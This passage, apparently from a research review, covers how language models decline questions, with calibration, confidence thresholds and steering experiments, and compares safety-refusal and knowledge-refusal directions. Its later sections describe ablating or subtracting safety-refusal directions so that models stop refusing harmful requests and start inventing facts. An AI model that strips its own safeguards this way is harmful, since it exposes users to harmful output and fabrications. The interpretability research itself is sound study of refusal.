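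The unknown-entity feature also affects recall. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads carry facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them to answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name even when the entity was known. The feature is a plausible case of shared machinery, in the sense of a common cause, because it affects both whether the model declines to answer and how well it can retrieve the facts. Weakening the feature might change both.

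Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a sign of uncertainty on questions the model tried to answer. In a Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, one feature was usually more active before a wrong answer than before a right one. Its AUROC was 73.2%, which means it would be more active for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time (chance would be 50%). In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases about missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The model answered all of these questions, so the feature can't have been strong enough to stop it. Entity recognition and error prediction therefore look like two different signals, though the evidence for the second is much weaker.

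### When the cue is a date

Other models don't decline by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei tested small models on ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. It includes obscure facts that were probably in the training data, as well as events from after the data ends. Earlier tests often combined questions about recent events with only easy questions about older facts, so a probe that seemed to predict errors could have been detecting how recent the event was. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

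| Questions | Number | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, older | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, older | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the training data ends | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Qwen declined none of the 296 older questions, although it got more than half of them wrong. For example, it named Konrad Adenauer, not Willy Brandt, as Chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974. Nearly all its refusals begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and a recent date in the question seems to trigger them. Qwen answers by default and needs a cue to decline. Llama 3.2 3B behaves more like Haiku, declining 97.5% of the recent questions that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suspects that whether a model answers or declines by default depends on how developers train it after its initial training on text.

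Some of Qwen's refusals contain false claims. One states that there is no United States Attorney General as of February 2025. A stricter grader with web access marked 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers. Qwen's most confident refusals also show no doubt at the token level. Their average probability was around 0.95 per token, about the same as for its most confident fabrications.

The activations are more informative. Kazei trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether it would refuse or confabulate (give a fluent, confident and wrong answer) on a question it failed. He compared them with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length and any year mentioned. In Qwen the probe was right 89.4% of the time, 7.4 percentage points better than the best classifier. The margin was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 points in Llama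 3.2 3B, within the variation between test splits. On two other sets of questions, though, the activations predicted Llama's refusals better than the question did, by 18 and 25 points. So the weak result is probably due more to how automatically Llama declines recent questions than to the lack of a signal.

The 7.4-point Qwen result is less secure than it may appear. The probe's advantage over a classifier based on the question's words fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points with the stricter grader's labels. A later audit also found wrong answers, false premises or ambiguity in 65 of the 400 answer-key entries it checked.

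Steering Qwen along the probe's direction changed the opening words of its replies much more often than it produced a refusal. A strong push towards refusal made all 30 wrong answers open with words typical of a refusal, but only 30% became real refusals. The rest opened with a phrase like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Supplying the opening words directly, without changing activations, also turned about a third into refusals. In Gemma, a moderate push turned 30–40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–20% for pushes of the same size in random directions.

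The opposite push turned 77% of Qwen's refusals into wrong answers, but 93% of its correct answers stayed correct. The facts behind those answers evidently don't depend on this direction. The experiment also gives little support to the idea that refusals hide correct answers, because very few came out when the refusals disappeared. (Kazei did not test whether the direction overlaps with the one for safety refusal.)

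Kazei also tested whether a probe on a model's activations can predict a correct answer. In Qwen, the probe was only 2.4 points better than the question features, so the activations before answering add little information about whether the answer will be right. In Llama, on a set of questions about less popular entities, the advantage was 24.9 points, and about 83% of it remained after Kazei removed the refusals. Llama's activations can therefore be used to predict whether it will answer correctly, as well as whether it will decline.

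### The confidence ranking and the threshold

A model's decision to decline a question can be split into two parts, confidence and a threshold. Confidence ranks questions from most to least likely to be answered correctly, and the threshold sets how far down that ranking the model keeps answering. An intervention can change either one alone.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has the relevant knowledge for 60 of them and gets 90% of those right. It can only guess on the other 40, and gets 10% of those right. Its confidence is 90% on each question it has the knowledge for and 10% on each one it guesses on.

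| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the 40 unknown questions | 54 | 6 | 40 | 90% |
| Answers everything | 58 | 42 | 0 | 58% |
| Declines 40 questions, but 10 of them are known | 46 | 14 | 40 | 77% |

The two rows differ only in the threshold, which is lower in the second. Lowering it raises the score on a test that counts right answers out of 100 from 54 to 58, but it also raises the number of falsehoods from 6 to 42. The confidence ranking is the same in both rows, with an AUROC of about 0.89. Calibration is also perfect in both, because 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right, and so are 10% of those given with 10% confidence. A user who sees only the answers would still get seven times as many falsehoods with the lower threshold.

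In the third row the model declines as often as in the first, but its ranking is worse, so it answers 10 questions it should have declined. Counting refusals alone would not reveal this difference.

The best threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining earns nothing, then answering with a probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That is positive only if

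p > c / (1 + c)

A model should always guess if there is no penalty for mistakes, but if a mistake loses three points, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. *I-CALM* (2026) applies this idea by stating the payoffs in the prompt. It builds on an argument by Kalai and colleagues that ordinary right-or-wrong grading discourages models from admitting ignorance.

### Do models use such a threshold?

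The best evidence that real models decline to answer when their confidence is low comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 difficult factual questions with four possible answers and recorded the probability it gave its choice. Then they asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option. Confidence in the first round was the best predictor of abstention in the second. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find the answer.

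They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and found that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The model shifts gradually from abstaining to answering as confidence rises. On their curve, it would still answer about 27% of the time at 57% confidence and abstain about 27% of the time at 97%.

Confidence explains only a modest part of GPT-4o's decisions to abstain. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined the other 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore 69.1%, a gain of only 5.4 points, while its number of correct answers fell by more than half. On a separate set of questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If GPT-4o had declined the 56.6% of questions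 where its confidence was lowest, its accuracy on the rest would have been above 90%, by a rough calculation.

The prompt may account for much of the gap. It warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, so the model could have abstained because the question looked faulty rather than because it didn't know the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) supports this reading. The researchers took questions with two possible answers on which models had chosen "Unknown", and asked the models again without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When asked why they had abstained, they nearly always replied that the question was unanswerable.

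Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether confidence affects abstention by steering Gemma 3 27B. They built a direction from questions on which the model was more or less confident, and pushed along it both ways. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Per hundred questions, right answers rose from about 20 to 50 and wrong ones from about 14 to 43. Lowering the threshold in the worked example has a similar effect, producing more right answers and many more wrong ones.

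They attribute 67% of the effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This split is hard to accept as stated because their measure of changed confidence includes the probability of choosing to abstain, which is nearly the outcome they wanted to explain. The direction has the same problem, since they defined it by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain. The experiment shows that a direction in the activations controls how often the model declines, but it doesn't clearly show that the direction represents confidence in the answer.

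The confidence threshold below which a model abstains varies greatly between models and prompts. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, so Kumaran and colleagues left it out of their analysis. They also told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence. With the first wording of this instruction, Gemma 3 27B abstained on under 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%, but with a paraphrase it abstained on every question when the requirement was 100%. The change of wording is unlikely to have changed what Gemma knew, so researchers who count only refusals can easily mistake a new threshold for a loss or gain of knowledge.

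### Doubt in words

Users usually see a model's confidence only through what it writes, such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I'm 90% confident". The internal basis for such statements seems partly separate from the signals that predict whether an answer is right.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction that represents expressed doubt in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had another model score how doubtful each answer sounded, then took the difference between the mean activations for questions with doubtful answers and those for questions with confident ones. Steering along this direction made the answers sound more or less doubtful. A direction computed from one set of questions also worked on others.

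One study compared expressed doubt with semantic uncertainty, which measures how much the meaning of an answer varies when the model answers the same question many times. Semantic uncertainty is low if every answer names Paris and high if the answers name six different cities. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic uncertainty was 0.59 on one set of questions but only 0.05 on a set about less popular entities. Some of the mismatch comes from the measure itself. A model that always replies "I don't know" counts as certain because its answers all have the same meaning, and Llama declined 42.8% of the questions about less popular entities.

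Ji and colleagues then added doubt to answers when semantic uncertainty was higher than the doubt the model expressed. The table gives the results as percentages, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Model | Wrong, before → after | Right, before → after | Declined, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
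| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

The intervention was meant to make the models hedge, but they also declined more often in every case. The doubt direction may partly represent knowledge refusal. In their original output, the models rarely expressed doubt without declining, so many of the doubtful examples used to find the direction could have been refusals, although Ji and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged hedging. Random directions, used as a control, also reduced confident errors somewhat. On the easiest set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of confident errors fell from 23.3% to 19.0% with the doubt direction and to 20.1% with a random one. The doubt direction was clearly better on the other two sets.

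A model's stated confidence is similarly separate from its accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both worked, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the cosine between their directions was below 0.04 in every layer. On trivia questions, for example, steering along a direction for stated confidence moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence from 48.1% to anywhere between 17.8% and 87.7%. The model was only rating its confidence, not answering, so there was no reason to expect its knowledge to change. Reading the accuracy signal and then steering stated confidence to match it reduced calibration errors by a factor of four to seven.

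The near-zero cosine between confidence and accuracy varies with the method and the task, however. When Miao and Ungar used differences of means instead of probes, the cosine was 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 if it also solved the problem in the same reply. In the second case, steering the model's stated confidence also made its answers worse. Whether confidence and accuracy can be changed separately therefore depends on the task.

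*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found evidence that a model stores a confidence value just after its answer and retrieves it when someone asks for a rating. A model processes text from left to right, so what it computes at that point can't depend on a later request. If steering there changes the rating, the model must already have stored something relevant to it. The same experiments suggest that the stored value contains more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from behaviour. They found that a model's stated confidence helped predict whether it would abstain even after they had accounted for its token probabilities, although it was a worse guide to whether the answer was right.

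Language models probably have more than one direction for confidence. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a Qwen3 model that changes how the model rates its chances of success on competition mathematics. Pushing along it made the model answer "yes" more often when asked whether a half-finished solution would turn out right. The same push made it answer "yes" less often when the question was reversed, so the direction isn't just a tendency to agree. The push also changed how often the model went back to revise its reasoning. By contrast, *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a direction for committing to an answer barely affected stated confidence. It moved the rating by less than one point on average on a scale from 0 to 9, while a direction built for confidence usually moved it by more than two when pushed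 downwards.

### Errors that no threshold catches

A model can lack knowledge without having low confidence, since it is more confident in some of its errors than in its typical correct answer. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) call an error a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds the average for its correct answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, between 20% and 69% of errors on a set of trivia questions met this definition, depending on how they measured confidence. Stated confidence gave the highest figures. A confidence threshold high enough to exclude these errors would also exclude many of the correct answers.

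Larger models made fewer errors, but delusions often made up a similar or larger share of them. When Xu and colleagues prompted models to decline questions they couldn't answer, the models were less likely to decline questions that had produced delusions than those that had produced other errors. Fine-tuning the models to reject their wrong answers also left a larger share of delusions than of other errors. This fits the Karpathy example, in which the sign of missing knowledge was itself wrong.

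*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes a practical method that fine-tunes a model to decline questions on which its own token probabilities were low, without anyone marking the answers right or wrong. In all six models tested, this worked about as well as training on marked answers. A control that trained the models on the same hard questions, without teaching them to decline, didn't reduce false answers. But this method also can't catch facts the model has confidently wrong, because the token probabilities don't distinguish them from facts it has right.

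### Calibration before and after a change in refusal

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured a model's calibration before and after weakening its safety refusal. This gap matters because a lower threshold for answering could explain much of the rise in falsehoods in the edited Qwen model's free answers, though not its lower score on the multiple-choice test.

The most closely related studies train models to abstain when they lack knowledge. *CalibraRL* (2026) rewards a model for answering correctly, for stating suitable confidence and for abstaining when it is unlikely to be right. After training, the model was better calibrated on the questions it answered, across three question sets. But the training also rewards suitable confidence directly, so the improvement can't show how a change in abstention alone would affect calibration. Calibration on answered questions can also improve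 just because a model stops answering those on which it was overconfident.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a better set of measurements. It reports the gap between confidence and accuracy, how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and how the balance of correct and wrong answers changes as the threshold rises. It would be fairly simple to take the same measurements on a model before and after an edit to its safety refusal. To be comparable, both versions would have to answer every question twice, first without the option to decline and then with it.

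If the edit only lowered the threshold, the ranking from the forced answers would stay the same and the extra falsehoods would come from questions the original model declined. The developers could then repair the model by using an instruction or a little training to raise the threshold again. If the edit damaged the ranking, as in the third row of the worked example, raising the threshold would still remove some falsehoods, but the model would lose more correct answers than before.

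## Is declining a harmful request the same internal act as admitting ignorance?

If weakening safety refusal also makes a model more willing to answer questions it knows nothing about, safety refusal and knowledge refusal most likely depend on something in common. Five papers from 2026 bear on this, and their results appear to conflict. The cosine between the two refusal directions is almost 0.8 in one paper but averages 0.05 in another, which used a nearly identical model. Differences in the prompts probably explain most of that gap. Together, the experiments suggest that the two refusals have different triggers but share whatever makes a model start declining. Weakening one seems to affect the other more in some models than in others.

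### One question, two reasons to decline

Son and colleagues use the most closely matched prompts. Each set of four has one request for each type of refusal and an answerable control for each request. When the two requests are for a person's phone number, the controls ask for the number of the Library of Congress or of an apartment building's management office. A language model wrote the prompts in 20 categories, from personal data to medical and legal advice. Filters reduced 600 candidate pairs to 269 complete sets, and Son and colleagues kept the 213 on which all six of their models declined both requests and answered both controls.

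The six models are Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each in its original form and after extra training to decline both unknown and harmful requests. Each refusal direction is the mean difference between the refused prompts and their controls. The cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, usually between a quarter and halfway through the layers, and stayed fairly high after that. Peaks were similar in two newer models (0.72 and 0.78) and on a separate set of 125 matched examples (0.76).

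The directions may be similar because the prompts are similar. Son and colleagues address this concern by comparing raw activations. In Llama, the cosine similarity is 0.90 between activations on the two refused prompts and 0.94 between activations on the two controls. If shared wording alone explained the similarity between the refused prompts, they should be at least as similar as the controls.

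That check doesn't fully test the claim, which is about differences between activations. Those differences include any change that both controls make to their requests. In the phone number example, both controls replace a named individual with an institution. This probably happened often, because the instructions for writing controls asked for public institutions on both sides. Part of the shared direction could therefore represent that a request is about a particular person rather than an institution, instead of representing refusal. Nobody has measured how large that part is.

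Son and colleagues also report that each refusal direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction. This sounds like further evidence, but it follows from the cosine. They define the common direction as the line halfway between the two refusal directions. If the angle between those directions is θ and its cosine is c, each direction is θ/2 away from the halfway line, so its projection is

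cos(θ/2) = √((1 + c)/2)

A cosine of 0.70 gives a projection of 0.92 and a cosine of 0.79 gives 0.95, exactly the reported range. Even two unrelated directions, with a cosine of 0, would have projections of 0.71 onto the direction midway between them. The lengths of the leftover parts, 0.32 to 0.39, equal √((1 − c)/2), where c is the cosine, so they add no information beyond the cosine either.

Their probes are more informative. A probe trained to distinguish both kinds of refused prompt from the controls beat a version trained on shuffled labels by about 0.45 in AUROC, close to the maximum possible. A probe trained to distinguish the two kinds of refused prompt from each other beat its shuffled version by only about 0.11. So at the end of the prompt, a probe can detect whether the model will decline much more reliably than it can detect the reason.

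### Why does one probe transfer better than the other?

Son and colleagues then tested each type of probe on the other type of refusal. A probe trained on safety refusals and their controls was right on 80–86% of the knowledge prompts. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was right on only 58–63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The gap appeared in all six models, in both orders of the extra training, and in the two newer models.

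They conclude that safety refusal relies more on the shared component, while knowledge refusal has more machinery of its own. A more mundane explanation is that the two probes had different cues to learn from. The knowledge probe was right about 95–96% of the time on its own kind of prompt, perhaps because an invented name is an easy cue. A probe that relied on this cue would be useless on the safety prompts, which contain no invented names. The safety probe was right only 82–86% of the time on its own prompts, and without such an easy cue, it may have had to learn something more general.

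Like a count of refusals, accuracy mixes two things, in this case how well a probe ranks prompts and where its dividing line sits. A probe could reliably rank refused safety prompts above controls and still score near 50% because its line is in the wrong place for them. Son and colleagues report accuracy for the transfer tests, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap would disappear if the line moved. The asymmetry is robust for these probes, but showing that it reflects refusal itself would require I-don't-know prompts with less obvious cues.

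### Does the model decide first and find the reason later?

Son and colleagues propose that refusal works in two steps, which they call commit-then-specify. A shared component first commits the model to declining. Later layers supply the reason, either that the model lacks the information or that the request is improper. If this is right, general interventions on refusal should affect both kinds of refusal, and changing only one kind would require targeting the later step.

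Their main evidence for the order comes from measuring, in every layer, how far each refusal extends along the part of the final-layer knowledge direction that doesn't lie along the common line. Both values were near zero through most of the network. In the last few layers, knowledge refusal moved in the positive direction and safety refusal in the negative one.

The opposite signs at the end follow from the definition, because when a line runs halfway between two directions, their leftover parts are always exactly opposite. The informative result is how late the split comes. Son and colleagues repeated the measurement with reference directions from other layers, and the split was still concentrated near the end. But they did not normalize the differences between activations, and activations generally get longer in later layers, so a split of constant relative size would also appear to grow.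 Dividing by the length of the difference in each layer would have controlled for this.

Other results support the "specify" half of the account. When Son and colleagues translated the final-layer directions into words for the retrained Llama, the common direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The contrast between the two refusals separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Removing the ten attention heads that contributed most to the knowledge-specific part also shrank it more than removing random heads did. (They measured the effect on the activations, not on what the model wrote.)

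The "commit first" half is less well supported. In the retrained Llama and Qwen, the heads that contribute most to the common direction are in roughly the last fifth of the layers, which is late for a commitment meant to come first. If the reason for refusing emerges sharply near the end, a probe for it should also improve sharply there, but Son and colleagues describe the same weak result in all layers.

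An experiment could test the order directly by removing each part. Removing the common part in early layers should stop both kinds of refusal, while removing the specific part in late layers should leave a model that still declines but gives no reason or the wrong one. Son and colleagues only added directions, which made the models decline more of the harmless controls, strongly in Llama and weakly in Gemma. In one matched pair they show, adding the specific parts also moved the stated reason towards missing information or safety.

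Joad and colleagues examined the stated reasons for refusal across many more responses. They steered three models along each of 11 refusal directions, using harmful requests that the models already declined, and had a language model classify the reasons given. With a direction derived from prompts that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited its own limitations. One steered model, asked how to steal money from an old lady, replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. With a direction derived from incomplete requests, the model replied that it couldn't understand the question. Steering had less effect on Llama's stated reasons, and safety remained the most common one for 9 of the 11 directions.

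Given these answers, the wording of a refusal is poor evidence of its cause. The request to rob an old lady was harmful whatever reason the model gave, and counting phrases such as "I don't know" would have misclassified some of these safety refusals as admissions of ignorance.

### Eleven directions and one control

Joad and colleagues drew their 11 sets of prompts from four datasets. Most of the sets concern harmful or inappropriate requests. Four others come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline or question, including incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, requests that need abilities the model lacks (such as transcribing a recording), and questions that treat the model as human. None of the sets isolates refusals due to missing knowledge, so the results apply to those refusals only by analogy.

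The paper describes all 11 directions as a single control because adding any of them has almost the same effect. But its main figures come from adding the directions so strongly that the models decline nearly every request. These figures can't show that the directions are alike, because any direction that made a model decline every request would give the same result.

The results for weaker pushes are better evidence. A push along the direction for crime that made Gemma decline 66% of harmless requests also made it decline 98% of harmful ones. The direction for questions that treat Gemma as human needed a stronger push to reach the same 66%, and Gemma then declined 100% of harmful requests. The trade-off is almost identical, so it seems fair to call the directions one control with different sensitivities, at least for adding refusals.

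Attempts to remove refusals gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety prompts and counted how many requests in each set the models still declined.

| Type of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crime | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Safety requests from CoCoNot | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Treats the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
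| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| No determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Needs an ability the model lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |

In most cases, the models still refused between 30% and 50% of the non-safety requests, but very few requests for hate speech or help with crime. Something besides the safety direction must support those non-safety refusals. But in Gemma, more than half of them disappeared, so the safety direction contributes to them too.

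The percentages for Llama and Qwen call for caution because Joad and colleagues chose the prompts based on what Gemma had refused, and the other two models might have answered some of them anyway. The results for CoCoNot's safety requests also suggest that there is no simple division between safety and non-safety refusals, since Llama still declined 43% of them, about the same share as in most of the non-safety sets.

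A larger test in the paper's appendix removed a general safety direction and pooled the types. Removing the direction ended 96% of Gemma's refusals on content-policy grounds but only 25% of its other refusals. The figures were 92% and 76% in Qwen, and 65% and 53% in Llama, although Qwen's behaviour may have determined which prompts were in Llama's test. The two kinds of refusal were clearly separable in Gemma, but much less so in the other two models.

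Joad and colleagues attribute the common behaviour to a core of sparse-autoencoder features. For each of the 11 sets, they ranked Gemma's features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones, and took the top 1,000. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. But a sparse autoencoder activates few features at once, so many of the 1,000 may have shown no difference between the two kinds of prompt. Ties among inactive features could then explain much of the overlap, by filling every list with the same entries.

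Steering with only the top ten features is better evidence that some of them matter. It raised refusals in both Gemma and Llama, while random features had much weaker effects. The meaning of the shared features is less clear. A language model labelled one feature as a sign of requests for harmful publicity when given one set of prompts, and as a sign of requests that a model lacks the ability to carry out when given another. The feature may represent what these requests have in common, or it may respond to two different things.

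### Evidence for two separate refusals

In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Son and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between the directions for safety refusal and knowledge refusal averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. The directions were also strongest at different depths. In Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the cosines at the best layer for safety refusal were −0.039 and 0.123.

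Aaliyan then removed the safety direction from Llama. Safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%, while knowledge refusals went from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be chance. This behavioural result is stronger evidence of independence than the small cosine, which can't establish independence by itself.

In the reverse experiment, removing the knowledge direction had only a weak effect, even though a probe could separate the prompts that called for knowledge refusal from the others with 100% accuracy. The direction may represent a fact about the question that the model can detect but doesn't depend on when it declines. If so, the small cosine doesn't measure how similar the safety direction is to the machinery of knowledge refusal.

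This distinction is even clearer in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026), which studied questions that no amount of knowledge could answer because a formal rule leaves no valid answer. For example, cot(−540°) is undefined, and asking Python whether the number 1 starts with the text "1" produces an error. Models often answer anyway, with 0 for the cotangent and "True" for the Python expression.

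Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, one direction in the activations separated impossible mathematics and code questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.94. The models had represented the impossibility before they began to answer. But that direction was nearly orthogonal to the one for safety refusal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087. Du and Hu conclude that the impossibility signal isn't connected to the refusal behavior the models learned in training.

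Before computing the direction for impossibility used to calculate the 0.087 figure, they removed the 100 directions along which activations on answerable questions vary most. They did this to discard differences in topic and format. Without this step, the average cosine is 0.240, and individual results range from 0.057 to 0.781. On average, the removed components account for about 81% of the magnitude of the cosine calculated without this step.

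Whether to prefer 0.087 or 0.240 depends on what the removed components represent. If they represent only topic and format, 0.087 is better. But some answerable questions are probably closer to provoking a refusal than others, and removing the components would also remove this variation. The result could then leave out part of the overlap between refusal and truthfulness.

Steering showed that the direction for impossibility affects what models write. In Mistral 7B, pushing either way along this direction changed whether the model treated a question as invalid, in both mathematics and code, by 33 to 44 percentage points more than a random direction did. Results in other models were mixed, and in one of them steering failed both ways in mathematics. Language models helped label the responses, and the researchers only partly checked the labels, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

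The steered responses rarely contained phrases such as "I cannot". A model can point out that an expression is undefined without refusing, and that is usually the better answer. Du and Hu tried to build a separate direction from outright refusals of impossible questions, but found no such refusals in the samples of 50 they examined for each model and subject, so they used responses that noted a problem instead. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the safety-refusal direction.

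They also compared six chat models with base models, mostly the ones the chat models were trained from. The cosine between impossibility and safety was already low in the base models, and chat training changed it by −0.008 to +0.110. So safety training did not cause the separation, and it doesn't seem to have connected the two.

### What explains the different cosines?

The cosines look less contradictory next to the prompts behind them. The table includes the 0.19 that Itai and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B.

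| Source | What the prompts had in common | Cosine with safety refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Both refusals used the same templates and topics | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Joad and colleagues, same dataset | Non-safety and safety requests both from CoCoNot | 0.55 to 0.72 |
| Joad and colleagues, different datasets | Non-safety requests from CoCoNot, safety requests from WildGuardMix | 0.13 to 0.31 |
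| Du and Hu, before removing components | Impossible questions and unrelated harmful requests | 0.24 on average |
| Itai and colleagues | Matched pairs within each type, but different sources for the two types | 0.19 |
| Aaliyan | Separate contrasting pairs for each type | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |

The choice of layer explains some of the spread, but not the main disagreement. Aaliyan's highest cosine across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18, while Son and colleagues' highest in Llama 3 8B was 0.79. Differences between models don't explain it either. In Gemma 2 9B, which both tested, Son and colleagues found 0.71 and Aaliyan found 0.12.

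Prompts are a much better explanation, and Joad and colleagues' data come close to a controlled test. In the same model and layer, the cosine between the directions for safety requests and incomplete requests is 0.13 when the safety requests come from WildGuardMix, a general safety dataset, and 0.55 when they come from CoCoNot. The directions for two sets of safety requests from different datasets have a cosine of 0.66, lower than the 0.72 between the directions for CoCoNot's safety requests and its questions with no determinate answer. The source of the prompts can therefore affect the cosine as much as the reason for refusing does.

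The cause is probably the benign prompts, which Joad and colleagues took entirely from WildGuardMix for these sets. Every direction built from CoCoNot therefore includes the difference in style between CoCoNot and WildGuardMix, along with the refusal. Two such directions resemble each other partly because they share this difference.

Leftover differences can push a cosine either way. Suppose each measured direction consists of a refusal part, a leftover part that is identical in both directions, and another leftover part that is unrelated to anything in the other direction. Let s be the identical part's share of the squared length, u the unrelated part's share, and c the true cosine between the refusal parts. If the three parts are at right angles to each other, the measured cosine is

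s + (1 − s − u)c

An identical leftover would have to make up 69% of the squared length to raise a true cosine of 0.19 to a measured 0.75, and unrelated leftovers would have to make up about 75% to lower a true cosine of 0.75 to a measured 0.19. Both shares seem too large for pairs as carefully matched as those of Son and colleagues or Itai and colleagues, so the true value is more likely somewhere in between. Son and colleagues' figure is probably too high because their two edits had more than refusal in common, and figures from unmatched prompts are probably too low.

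Even perfectly clean pairs could give different cosines, because a difference of means contains both the reason for refusing and the decision to refuse. Son and colleagues kept only the sets where every model refused both times, so the decision is fully present in both directions. Models almost never refused Du and Hu's questions outright, so the difference there contains the reason and very little of the decision. One would expect a low cosine if the two refusals share a decision but have different causes.

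This selection can't account for everything, because Llama in Aaliyan's study declined 82% of the unknown questions and the cosine was still close to zero. The final selection step in Son and colleagues' work also removed only about a fifth of their sets, although earlier filters had already favoured prompts likely to be refused. Their refusal counts also call for some caution, because in their validation the original Llama refused 21% of one standard set of harmful requests and 100% of the unsafe requests in another.

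The kind of unanswerable question matters as well. A question about an invented novelist, a request with a missing word and the cotangent of −540° all lack a good answer, but a model has to detect a different problem in each. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, unfamiliar names strengthen a default tendency to decline. An undefined cotangent contains no unfamiliar name, and a model that detects the problem may have no trained tendency to refuse. Du and Hu's near-zero cosine therefore doesn't show that ignorance about a person is equally far from safety refusal.

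### Does weakening one refusal weaken the other?

Users mainly need to know whether a model with weaker safety refusal will also stop admitting that it doesn't know something. Itai and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with harmful requests, questions about invented things, and ambiguous questions, such as asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out without saying which version. They computed each direction from 64 matched pairs and measured abstention on 128 others.

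Subtracting the safety direction reduced abstention on all three kinds of question. In the case of the invented actress, Qwen's written reasoning normally includes a statement that it can't recall a film character called Susie Trenton. After the subtraction, the reasoning treats Trenton as one of the main characters, names the non-existent Emily Lacey as the actress, and repeats the claim as if that verified it. So the model wasn't acknowledging its ignorance in its reasoning and then hiding it in the reply.

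Subtracting the direction for ambiguous questions could have a similar result. Asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country, Qwen normally replies that there is no such country. After the subtraction, it placed Pineworth in a series of fantasy novels and credited their author with the anthem. But subtracting this direction had almost no effect on harmful requests. The difference may partly reflect how firmly Qwen refuses each kind of request. It already refused every harmful request in the test, and if it did so by a large margin, the subtraction could have weakened those refusals without turning any of them into an answer.

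The actress example shows that a model can answer with a falsehood, but Itai and colleagues counted abstentions and not falsehoods, so we don't know how often this happens. Still, a drop in abstention on questions about invented things suggests the model has become less truthful, because any direct answer to them is likely to be made up.

Aaliyan's result in Llama seems to conflict with this, but Aaliyan removed the safety direction, while Itai and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount of it. As with a truth direction, removing the safety direction v from an activation x changes the reading along the knowledge direction k by −(v·x)(k·v). Subtracting an amount m of v changes it by −m(k·v).

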